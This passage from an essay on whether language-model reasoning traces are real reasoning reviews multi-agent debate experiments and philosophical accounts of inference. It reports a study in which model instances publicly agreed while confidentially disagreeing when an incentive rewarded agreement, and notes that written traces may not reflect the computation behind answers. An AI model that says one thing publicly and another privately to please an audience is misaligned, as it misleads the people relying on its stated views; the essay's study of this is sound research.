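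Objections in a reasoning trace resemble those of a devil's advocate in a different way. A sincere dissenter who gets a poor reply still disagrees and can say so again, whereas an objection in a trace returns only if the network makes it probable again. R1's objection about the benzene ring did return, but the chemistry still did not fit, which served as a reminder. An objection might not return when the problem provides no such reminder.

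### Disagreement without a change of mind

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested something close to an appointed devil's advocate in language models. Committees of two or three model instances discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some committees used a single model throughout, some three models from one family, and some models from three developers. Before each reply, the model received an instruction to be friendly, an instruction to be hostile, or no instruction about tone.

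Tone had a large effect on what the models wrote. They strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. But their answers to the survey questions hardly changed. In every kind of committee, members ended with the option they had started with more than 92% of the time.

In a further test, Qian privately instructed one member of a pair to oppose what the other had just written. The other member then strongly agreed in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 50.0% in the ordinary debates, and mostly replied with qualified disagreement. It changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, did endorse its reasons less strongly. Its average endorsement of its own earlier statement, on a seven-point scale, was 5.54 after the forced objection, compared with 6.76 after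 meaningless filler of similar length.

Forced opposition thus produced a lot of visible conflict but almost no revision, so conflicts in a trace don't necessarily indicate that a model is revising its answers. However, the questions had no correct answers, so a critic could not prove an answer wrong. The members also tended to agree from the start, which gave them little reason to change their answers. With no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with each other in 65–92% of replies.

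Committees of different models disagreed much more openly than committees of copies of one model, but their members changed their answers about as rarely. Members who did change their answers had usually conceded a point explicitly first. In one such case, the other member had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which the first member's reasoning had left out. Qian concludes that giving committee members different information or tools matters more than giving them different personalities, but did not test this.

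A model can also express two positions on the same question at once. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) set up conversations between two instances of a model about decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. At every turn, each instance gave a public reply and a confidential one that the other could not see. When the scenario made it advantageous for one instance to agree publicly, for example because a grant depended on the other party, its two replies took different sides about 40% of the time, up from about 3% normally. With such an incentive, the rate among the ten models ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

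Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat either the confidential reply or the public one as the model's real belief. The model wrote both for an audience described to it. The experiment does show that model instances can agree in a dialogue without one persuading the other, because the pressure in the scenario was enough to produce agreement.

### Debate compared with a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate between copies of a model makes them more accurate on questions that have correct answers. They gave seven sets of questions to five instances of the same model. Each instance answered alone, then spent several rounds reading the others' answers and revising its own, after which the group voted. They compared this final vote with a vote on the five original answers.

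With Qwen2.5-7B, a single instance averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and a simple vote 76.9%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Debate therefore beat a single instance, but voting without debate did better still. The Qwen result depends heavily on one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. With Llama, voting was ahead on the other sets too.

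Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Each instance holds a number of counts for each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the counts. When it reads other answers, it adds one count for each. Suppose that it starts with A counts in total, of which a share p support the right answer, and then reads n answers from instances whose average probability of being right is also p. It can expect np of those answers to be right, so its expected new share is

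(pA + pn)/(A + n) = p

If an instance has ten counts and six of them support the right answer, p is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers it reads will be right, giving nine counts out of fifteen, which is still 0.6. If all five are right, p rises to 0.73, and if only one is right, p falls to 0.47. This makes p a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual instances did stay roughly flat from round to round.

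The proof is sound, but its model of debate ignores the quality of arguments. Each answer counts as one vote, whether a careful derivation or a wild guess supports it. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, debate is useful because listeners give good arguments more weight than bad ones. The theorem shows that copies of a language model gain nothing, on average, from merely counting each other's answers. Whether they do more than count is an empirical question, and the flat accuracy suggests that in these experiments they mostly did not.

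In one variant, the researchers used the answer key to prevent any instance that gave the right answer from changing it. With five rounds of debate, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%. No real system has the key, but the result shows that the right answer often came up in the discussion without becoming the final answer. Telling instances to keep an answer that matched the majority, or sometimes to adopt the majority's answer, brought the average to about 76% after two rounds, still slightly below the simple vote.

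Another of their tests came closer to a society of thought by giving the copies different roles. On school mathematics, the roles were an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. They lowered the average accuracy of a single instance from 87% to 80%, and voting (94%) again beat every form of debate. On professional medicine questions, with a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the best debate reached 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, both better than anything the identical copies had achieved. This is weak evidence in favour of simulated expertise, since the best debate beat the vote by only about five questions.

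### Answering a particular argument

In an ordinary debate of this kind, every instance reads all the answers and receives a general request to revise, but none has to find the fault in a particular step. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) added a stage in which each of four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B writes to every other copy to support, rebut, refine or ask about the recipient's reasoning.

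| | One answer | Ordinary debate | Debate with targeted replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.1% | 29.8% | 35.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 52.8% | 54.1% | 58.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 77.2% | 77.9% | 79.3% |

These figures are for the average instance after the last round, so they are evidence against the view that copies of one model can never do more than count votes. However, the replies took a lot of computation, adding 48 messages to the 20 answers that four instances write over five rounds. Bao and colleagues report that experiments controlling for the number of calls also support their method, but their main comparison doesn't include a simple vote among independent answers, the baseline that ordinary debate failed to beat.

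The gain was smallest on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen because people often believe the wrong answer. But scores on TruthfulQA were already high, which left fewer errors to correct. As a share of the errors that remained after ordinary debate, the gains were similar, at about 8% on the mathematics and science questions and 6% on TruthfulQA. The smaller gain is therefore not strong evidence that copies share their misconceptions and can correct only each other's slips.

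Pecher's dissertation, which tests Mercier and Sperber's theory on language models, also used TruthfulQA and had each model criticise all the others. Four different models, ranging from 3 to 675 billion parameters, drew closer together and improved as a group over four rounds. When they received irrelevant text instead of criticism, the improvement disappeared and the smaller models got worse. When each model revised its answers alone, scores barely changed. Groups of four identical models did not improve either, whatever the model's size.

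This fits the theory well, because the gain required both real criticism and members who differed. It also fits a simpler explanation. In a group of unequal models, a weak one can improve by adopting a strong one's answers, but a group of identical models has no stronger member. Some of the mixed group's improvement may therefore have come from shared knowledge rather than argument. The study did not compare its results with those of a vote, and its test of identical models used only 50 questions, too few to rule out a gain as small as the one Bao's team found on TruthfulQA.

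For ten of the questions, Pecher also judged by hand whether each criticism supported the right answer. His figures imply that revised answers were right about 90% of the time after such criticism and 53% of the time after misleading criticism. The models therefore seem to have responded to the content of the criticism, though easy questions would produce both more good criticism and more right answers. He prompted the critics to look for faults, so they were acting as devil's advocates. Such assigned dissent can evidently help when the critic is a different model that may know something the first does not.

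### Training one model on its own rival answers

Copies of a model may gain little from reading each other's answers because nobody has trained them to judge a rival answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems from scratch. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied R1-Zero) added a second task in *Learning from Self-Debate*. The model first writes eight answers to a problem. A program picks two of them, in one version the most common answer and the runner-up, and shows them to the model as a short conversation. The model must then examine both and produce a final answer. Correct answers earn a reward at both stages.

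They tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems. After ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% with a simple vote and 53.6% after a round of debate, so debate slightly lowered accuracy. After self-debate training, the copies averaged 56.7% with a vote and 61.6% after debate. Smaller models benefited less. Debate accuracy rose from 52.9% to 57.7% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 33.6% to 35.8% for a three-billion-parameter model.

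To explain this, Liu and colleagues extend the counting model with what they call private critique. Besides adding a count for each answer it reads, an instance adds some counts according to its own examination of the arguments. The expected share of the right answer then becomes

p + δ/(A + C)

where C is the total number of counts added in the round, and δ measures how far the critique favours the right answer beyond the instance's existing belief. In the example with ten counts and p at 0.6, suppose that the instance reads five answers and adds five more counts by critique. If the critique only reflects what it already believed, three of those five go to the right answer, δ is 0, and p stays at 0.6. If four go to the right answer, δ is 1 and p rises to 0.65.

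The same formula implies that debate should have diminishing returns, because A grows every round and the same δ has less effect. The instances also read more of the same text each round, so their errors become more correlated and a final vote among them helps less. On three of the four sets of problems, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then fell.

The training also improved the model when it worked alone. Average accuracy on single attempts rose from 52.7% to 56.3% for the largest model, and by one to two points for the others. This is some of the best evidence that a single network can gain from working through its own conflicting answers. Extra practice may account for part of the improvement, since the method has the model write up to eight more responses to each problem. The contribution of the conflict itself is also uncertain. When the program chose two answers at random, so that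 they sometimes agreed, the largest model still reached 60.0% in debate, and the smallest scored the same as it had with conflicting pairs.

*Mixture of Debaters* (Liang, 2026) moves the debate into the system's architecture and reports better accuracy than conventional multi-agent debate, with 87% fewer tokens, on tasks that combine text with other media such as images. If that result holds up, different parts of one system can correct each other without writing out a conversation.

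Self-debate training also differs from an ordinary reasoning trace. The model writes its rival answers separately, so a mistake in one does not lead to a mistake in the other, and it completes each answer before judging it. In a trace by R1, the model writes an objection with the original claim already in its context, often before it has finished working that claim out. It can still catch mistakes this way, but if it abandons a correct line of thought too early, it has no independent attempt that supports that line.

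## What would make the behaviour reasoning and not an imitation of it?

A spell-checker catches mistakes without reasoning about them. A model that catches its own mistakes, or improves by working through rival answers it has produced, might also be doing something useful that only resembles reasoning. To tell whether it is reasoning, we need a standard for what counts, and philosophers disagree about that standard even for people.

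The end of the Countdown trace with the target of 75 is a convenient test case. There, the results of 46 + 54 and 52 − 77 add up to the answer. If a person had written these lines while solving the puzzle, we would readily call them reasoning.

### Conclusions that depend on the premises

By a functional standard, a system is reasoning when the content of some of its states reliably leads to other states that the first ones support. A state can be a person's belief or a pattern of activity in a network. The standard doesn't depend on what the system is made of or whether it is aware of anything.

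The philosopher Hilary Kornblith defends a view of this kind in *On Reflection* (2012). A frog will swallow birdshot that someone rolls past it as if it were a fly, and will do so every time. By contrast, the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, stops pretending for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines what it sees with information it has stored, and the content of both determines what it does.

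Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, argues that the content of one thought can bring on another without the thinker inferring anything. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. A functional standard therefore also has to require that the first state support the second, which rules out this case because having fun is no evidence of suffering.

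A mere association can produce the same answer as a good inference. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives the example of smoke and fire. Language models often follow "smoke" with "fire" because the two words occur together in their training text. Smoke is also good evidence of fire, so this step alone does not reveal whether the model has inferred anything. We can find out by changing the premises. If a story is set in a theatre with a smoke machine, a system that reasons should stop expecting a fire.

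The same test works on the puzzle. Let p be a premise, p′ a changed version of it, and c′ the conclusion that p′ supports. The sensitivity of the conclusion to the premise is

S = P(c′ | p′) − P(c′ | p)

Changing 54 to 55 in the trace should change the sum from 100 to 101. If the model writes 101 in 98% of continuations after the change and in 1% without it, S is 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. A model reciting a memorised solution would keep writing 100, and S would be close to 0.

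Adding an irrelevant premise should not change the conclusion. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The models date from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but it shows how a model can fail the functional standard while its text reads well.

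As Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* points out, such individual failures cannot establish that a model lacks the ability to reason. Most people fail Wason's card puzzle when they work alone, but psychologists don't conclude that they cannot reason. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that large language models regularly draw reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the subjects people reason about, which no other kind of AI system does. Even a model that answered by repeating a passage from its training data would have to work out which passage fitted the question, which is itself a hard inference problem.

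The functional standard assumes that a model's internal states represent something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein review the main philosophical theories of representation and find it plausible on several of them that language models represent things. They are less sure that these representations amount to beliefs and desires.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a stricter version, on which the step must depend on the form of the premises. A system infers "G(X)" from "F(X)" and "if F(X), then G(X)" when a rule built into its architecture responds to that form, whatever F and G stand for. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) cites evidence that networks of the kind used in language models do not handle variables this way. A high S would therefore not be enough for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and a low S would not rule out reasoning, because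 a system can have the rule and still make many slips.

On any of these versions, it does not matter who seems to be speaking in a trace. An objection contributes to the reasoning if the conclusion changes when the objection is sound and not otherwise. The same would be true of a check written without a change of voice.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's own standard, which he calls the taking condition, is stricter. A person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The depressive fails this condition because he doesn't regard having fun as a reason to believe in suffering.

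Boghossian argues that inferring has to be an action under the thinker's control, and he derives this from what we want the notion of inference for. Someone who infers makes the premises her reason for the conclusion, and others can assess that reason as good or bad and hold her responsible for it. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is to blame for digesting badly, because it is not something we do.

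Much everyday inference does not feel like this. People who remember that it rained last night conclude at once that the streets are wet, without asking whether the rain supports that conclusion. Boghossian replies that they tacitly take it to support the conclusion. The view also risks a regress, a problem that goes back to Lewis Carroll. If "these premises support this conclusion" were one more premise, the thinker would have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian answers that a general state can guide what we do without a further inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left does not have to deduce each time that she should hit one.

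Other philosophers doubt that inference must meet this condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, rejects Boghossian's account. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, keeps the condition but outlines an unreflective form of taking that animals could share with people.

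Words like "so" and "which means" in a reasoning trace do not show that the model meets the condition, because a printed textbook contains the same words and cannot take one claim to support another. The condition requires a state that registers the premises' support for the conclusion and produces the conclusion. To look for such a state in a network, researchers would have to disable the suspected state while leaving the premises in place, and see whether the conclusion disappeared. The experiments on faithfulness show that some sentences in the trace affect the answer, but they do not isolate such a state.

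Boghossian's other reason for excluding machines is that we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for what they do, not the machines themselves. He says he is choosing to study the kind of inference that matters for judging a thinker's rationality, and he allows that Kornblith's account may describe what people are tempted to call inference in animals and computers. So the two philosophers disagree less about machines than they seem to, since Boghossian need not deny that R1 reasons in Kornblith's sense.

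The philosopher Mark Richard also holds that reasoning requires responsibility, but he relaxes the requirement of control. In his example, a light fails to go on, and an automatic process produces the thought that I probably pulled a wire loose when I changed the bulb. I did not perform that process, but I can accept, reject or check the thought, so I am responsible for keeping it. His account fits a trace with an inner critic unusually well, because there too a proposal appears and is kept or dropped in the text that follows. On Richard's view, the critic's lines would be part of what makes the process reasoning. But the model lacks, or at least has not been shown to have, somebody who chooses to keep the proposal.

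### Could a model only be associating?

Gottlieb and colleagues have made the most direct recent attempt to apply the philosophy of inference to language models. They start from Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that language models do not think, because a system that thinks must mostly infer correctly and language models would not. Gottlieb and colleagues reject that requirement, since a pupil who makes a bad inference in her homework has still made an inference, and so has still thought. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association.

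Their test depends on what can change a step from one thought to another. A person who has vomited after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel sick when she smells it again, even if she learns that poison caused the vomiting and not the fish. Learning this does not help because the link between the smell and the sickness is an association. One can weaken it by extinction (presenting the smell many times without the sickness) or by counterconditioning (pairing the smell with something pleasant). If one can change a step directly only in these ways, and not by giving reasons, the step is probably associative.

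Gottlieb and colleagues review the ways of changing a language model. They think further pre-training resembles extinction. A model that had read only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously", but would stop doing so after reading enough of Wikipedia. They think fine-tuning with human ratings resembles counterconditioning, since low scores discourage a response. Changing the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random, does not target any particular step.

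Conversation is the difficult case. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model can stop treating it as the capital of Texas. Models can also pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. Shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can answer 9 for 4. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this does not look much like associative learning, but they deny that the model is responding to reasons. They argue that someone acts for a reason only if she believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, lie in its parameters, which do not change during a conversation. They conclude that what the user types cannot become a belief of the model, or a reason for which it acts.

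This is the weakest point in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument, because people reason from things they do not believe. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician supposes that it is one and derives a contradiction. Boghossian counts movement between suppositions as inference. If a model can hold a supposition in its current activity, without storing it in its parameters, then its trace can contain steps that change in response to reasons. R1's reminder that its ingredient has no benzene ring changed the chemistry steps that followed, without any retraining. Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that nothing in a network's temporary activity counts as a supposition, but they would need a separate argument for that.

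### Answering for what one says

Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that reasoning belongs to a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to it. Others may then rely on the claim, ask what entitles her to it, and expect her to withdraw it if she cannot answer. Everyone keeps a kind of score of who is committed to what. This is a modern form of the old idea that reasoning consists in answering possible challengers.

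Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies the scorekeeping account to language models and concludes that humans do all the scorekeeping. People decide whether an output is correct, are accountable for using it, and give it whatever standing it has. This is true however capable the model is. Having a commitment means holding a position in a practice, as the guarantor of a loan does, so no benchmark could detect it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

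In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examines a smaller case, a short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad asks whether the explanation commits the model to anything, whether the model can lose its entitlement to claims that conflict, and whether it is bound by how it resolves the conflict. These are good questions to ask about a reasoning trace too. The repeated sum in the Countdown trace from step 120 shows poor tracking of what has already been claimed, while the answered objection in R1's chemistry trace shows much better tracking.

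But Brandom has in mind a score kept by participants who answer to one another, and a trace has no such participants. If the critic's objection goes unanswered, no one has failed anyone, and when the trace ends, nobody is left to be held to it. A castaway who works out the times of the tides also has no one to answer to, and it would be odd to deny that she is reasoning. Brandom's followers can say that she learned to reason among people who corrected her, and that she would have to answer for her mistakes if a ship arrived. A model learned from the writings of such people, and users often correct it, but it does not stay bound by their corrections.

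Another difficulty is whether models mean what they write. Brandom holds that a word's meaning depends on the inferences it takes part in, including those from seeing something to saying it and from saying it to acting. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) concludes that models trained only on text may fit a more extreme theory, hyper-inferentialism, on which relations between sentences are enough for meaning. Models that also process images could fit Brandom's own view more closely, which would bring them closer to meaning what they write but not to taking responsibility for it.

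### The room and the table

John Searle's well-known thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is meant to show that producing the right text is never enough for understanding. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English and baskets of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers, but he understands no Chinese. Since a computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

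The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not know what any of the characters meant.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on whether the answers are new. He did not limit the rulebook to stored replies, so it could contain a language model's parameters and instructions for multiplying them. For the three-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues trained, following those instructions would take about six billion arithmetic steps per token. At one step a second, the man in the room would need about 190 years to produce a single token such as "wait". A process this long makes it hard to trust our intuitions about what such a system would lack, but the man still wouldn't understand Chinese.

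Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, so it bears on reasoning only if reasoning requires understanding. One could hold that the rules for using the signs in "46 + 54 = 100" are nearly all there is to understand about it, but the word "aromatic" also refers to molecules outside the text. Searle would reject this exception for arithmetic, because he thinks the figures on a calculator's display mean something only to its users.

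Some people think genuine reasoning requires consciousness as well as understanding. That standard would exclude the large share of human inference that happens without awareness. It could still be right for a narrower sense of reasoning, in which the thinker is aware of the reasons. But there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and findings about a global workspace in Claude would settle the question only for people who already accept the global workspace theory of consciousness.

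*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a given length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints its next line. It would seem intelligent from the outside, but it works nothing out, because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

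One could build such a table for Countdown. If the four numbers and the target all lie between 1 and 100, and numbers may repeat, there are 4,421,275 sets of numbers and about 442 million puzzles, whose solutions would fit on a laptop. The small model in Kim's experiment saw at most 32,000 puzzles during reinforcement learning, fewer than one in 10,000, and still solved more than half of the puzzles held back for testing. Some puzzles may also have appeared in its pre-training text, but the model was clearly not just looking up answers.

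R1's parameters could not store a table of replies for open conversation. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible texts of 100 tokens, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. R1 must therefore compute its replies in some way, unlike Block's machine, which looks them up.

Block's conclusion still applies, because a system can be more than a lookup table and still not reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports Kambhampati's working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the models combine steps that resemble steps in their training data, and a check rewards them when the result is correct.

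Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. No earlier text contained the solution, so the model cannot have retrieved it whole. It could have retrieved the pieces, but human mathematicians also build new proofs from known techniques. On a functional standard, the model's work counts as reasoning if it chose each piece because that piece supported the result.

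Kambhampati's hypothesis predicts that a model that has not learned the underlying procedure will fail once a problem needs more steps than its training prepared it for. Researchers at Apple reported such a collapse in 2025. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. If he is right, that removes one piece of evidence for retrieval, although a better-trained retriever would also manage more steps before failing.

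### Simulated storms and simulated arguments

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Why should a simulation of thinking produce thought?

Whether simulating something produces it depends on what is being simulated. A storm consists of moving air and water, and a program that predicts it contains neither. A game of chess consists of moves that follow the rules, so two programs that simulate a game are playing one. Similarly, anyone who correctly simulates adding 46 and 54, step by step, gets the sum.

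The word "argument" can refer to a set of statements or to a movement of thought. Boghossian calls the first, which has premises and a conclusion, an argument and the second an inference. A simulated argument in the first sense is an argument. If a character on stage presents a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes, the audience has heard a valid proof. But this doesn't show that the actor inferred anything, since he may have learned the lines without understanding them.

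An actor who performs a proof on stage, however, is repeating work that somebody did beforehand. When a model correctly solves a problem that nobody has solved before, the steps from problem to solution must have taken place somewhere in its computation. This is a strong reason to think that the model was doing more than acting, but it does not show that those steps were the ones in the text, or that they amount to inference in Boghossian's sense.

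Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, count simulated reasoning as genuine. They describe reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. In their view, a reasoning model does what a person does when thinking a problem through, and it can correct itself from its own output, which a parrot cannot. They therefore want people to stop calling language models "stochastic parrots". They also note that children learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults often use shortcuts whose principles they don't understand.

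Kempt and Lavie's account is useful because it allows that imitation can also be reasoning. A child who copies long division from her teacher until it comes out right is doing long division. But they consider the model's reasoning brittle, and do not claim that it is like ours in every way. In their view, it is brittle because it lacks common sense and grounding in experience, and because one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

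If behaviour alone were enough, though, Block's table would be reasoning too. Kempt and Lavie can exclude it only by requiring that the capacity be the system's own, which is a claim about what happens inside the system. They also mention, as a safety problem, that a model can sometimes reach the same result when meaningless filler replaces its written steps. In those cases the model can't be reasoning by simulating a person who thinks aloud, because it has written nothing that resembles thinking.

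*Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (Chang, 2024) uses the same comparison to argue the opposite, that a model's simulated reasoning should not be treated as real because the model has no experience or intentions. The simulation can still be useful, just as an actor can move an audience without feeling the grief he portrays. But the comparison works less well for reasoning than for a feeling like grief, because an actor who plays a shopkeeper and correctly adds up a bill has done the arithmetic and reached the right total, even though he is acting.

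Chang also holds that no system can fully validate its own reasoning, so he prefers to have several models check each other. He cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems in support. Independent checking is valuable, but the theorems are about what formal systems can prove, and they don't prevent a person or a program from finding a mistake in their own arithmetic.

### Mumbling to oneself

Kambhampati objects mainly to treating the models' intermediate text as reasoning, and does not deny that the models solve hard problems. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* argues that calling this text "thinking" does harm, because it confuses people about how the models work and leads to questionable research. He told Quanta Magazine that the tokens are like words someone mumbles to jog their memory, which hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

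The magazine's author connects this with a warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised them to use a label such as "G0034" and then try to convince someone that G0034 did any understanding. The name "society of thought" is open to the same criticism. If Kim and colleagues had called their four behaviours G1 to G4, the data would show that G1 to G4 are more common in reasoning models, but calling them "social" would require separate evidence.

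Renaming the text does not settle whether the model reasons, however. If filler can sometimes replace a trace, the computation that produces the answer must happen elsewhere in the network, and that computation might still meet a functional standard. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes a method in which the model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input and writes no words. A model that solved problems this way could be an excellent reasoner without producing any "wait", "we" or personas to count as signs of a society.

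### One reasoner with several parts to play

A trace can be reasoning without being reasoning from several perspectives. The solution to the puzzle with the target of 75 passes a functional test if the last sum depends on the two before it, and that dependence requires only one perspective.

Murray Shanahan's work on role play helps show what a further perspective would have to be. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a chatbot as playing a character, or more precisely as keeping open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. Its example is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it truthfully. A model can answer "no" when the user asks whether the object is larger than a car without having chosen an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times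 from the same point in the conversation, the model may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies.

A critic in a reasoning trace might sound like someone with a settled view but have no view until the model writes its next line. Resampling the trace from just before the critic speaks would help test this. If the critic objected in some continuations and agreed in others, it had no position to express.

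Cameron Jones also cautions against concluding that a model reasons because its performance is convincing. At a Montreal workshop that James Evans opened with a talk on societies of thought, Jones argued that language models are distorted simulations of human social reasoning. *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (Samiei, 2026) reports that Jones described experiments in which judges took some models for human at least as often as they did real people. Jones thinks this may reflect how well models reproduce the cues that people rely on. The models did worse than people on controlled tests of understanding other minds, especially when the tests involved one person's beliefs about another's beliefs.

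Those tests are closer to the matter than they may seem. In a typical one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, one has to keep what she believes apart from what is true. A trace with two real perspectives needs the same separation, because the critic must not start to accept whatever the proposer has just written. A model that is good at sounding like two people and weaker at keeping track of what each believes would produce the kind of trace that a judge counts as a dialogue, with less behind it than the count suggests. (Newer models may do better on these tests.)

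The standards also set different requirements for having more than one perspective. A functional standard requires separate states that lead towards different conclusions, and researchers must be able to alter each without altering the other. The taking condition allows one thinker to hold several perspectives, because a person torn over a decision can take one fact to support a view and another to support its opposite. Brandom's practice requires separate parties, since people cannot demand reasons from themselves in quite the way others can. If reasoning requires consciousness, a single subject with two views in mind would be enough, as in human inner dialogue.

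The table shows whether current reasoning models meet each standard. The first row is the purely behavioural standard that Kempt and Lavie nearly adopt.

| Standard | Evidence that it is reasoning | Verdict now | Evidence of several perspectives | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model works through new problems and solves them | Yes | The text reads like an exchange of views | Yes, but one person thinking aloud would pass too |
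| Functional | Conclusions change with relevant premises and not with irrelevant ones | Often yes, though unevenly | Separate internal states favour different conclusions, and each can change alone | Not shown |
| Taking condition | The model draws the conclusion because it takes the premises to support it, and is responsible for doing so | No for Boghossian; open if an unreflective form of taking is enough | Conflicting views of what the evidence supports, each able to decide the answer | Not shown |
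| Brandom's practice | The model undertakes commitments and answers for them to others | No, under present arrangements | Separate parties who can hold each other to account | No |
| Understanding or consciousness | An accepted account of what understanding or consciousness requires, and signs that the model meets it | No for Searle; unsettled otherwise | One subject with more than one view in mind | Unsettled |

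## Does an origin in optimisation count against it?

Most of these standards concern what a system does now, but many doubts about reasoning models concern how they came to do it. The reward in the Countdown run depended only on the final equation and the layout, so two traces that matched on both would have received the same reward, even if an objection changed the answer in one and had no effect in the other. According to the objection from origin, the dialogue is therefore just whatever text raised the score. On this view, it resembles people weighing each other's views because the model had read a great deal of text by such people, and nothing in the training required the model to weigh anything.

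Human reasoning also came from optimisation. Natural selection kept whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not it led them to the truth, and nobody concludes from this that people do not reason. Dismissing something because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, and the dream is irrelevant. If Mercier and Sperber are right that reasoning evolved to persuade listeners and judge speakers, evolution selected for truth even less directly than training that rewards correct sums.

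In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Alvin Plantinga argued that if unguided evolution produced our minds, we have no good reason to trust them, because selection acts on behaviour, and a creature with false beliefs can still behave in ways that help it survive. He took this as a reason to reject naturalism, not to deny that people reason. The usual reply is that false beliefs tend to make survival less likely. The equivalent reply for models would be that bad reasoning tends to lower a model's score. But bad written reasoning doesn't always do so, since the small models trained on search records from the wrong mazes solved slightly more mazes than those trained on the right ones.

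An origin in optimisation does not rule out reasoning, but the comparison with evolution does not show that the dialogue is reasoning either. The peacock butterfly has eyes on its head and four large spots on its wings that look like eyes. Natural selection preserved the eyes because they help butterflies see, and the spots because they frighten birds. A better version of the objection is that the dialogue in a trace may only look like reasoning, as the spots only look like eyes, and that its training history is evidence of this.

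### What the dialogue is for

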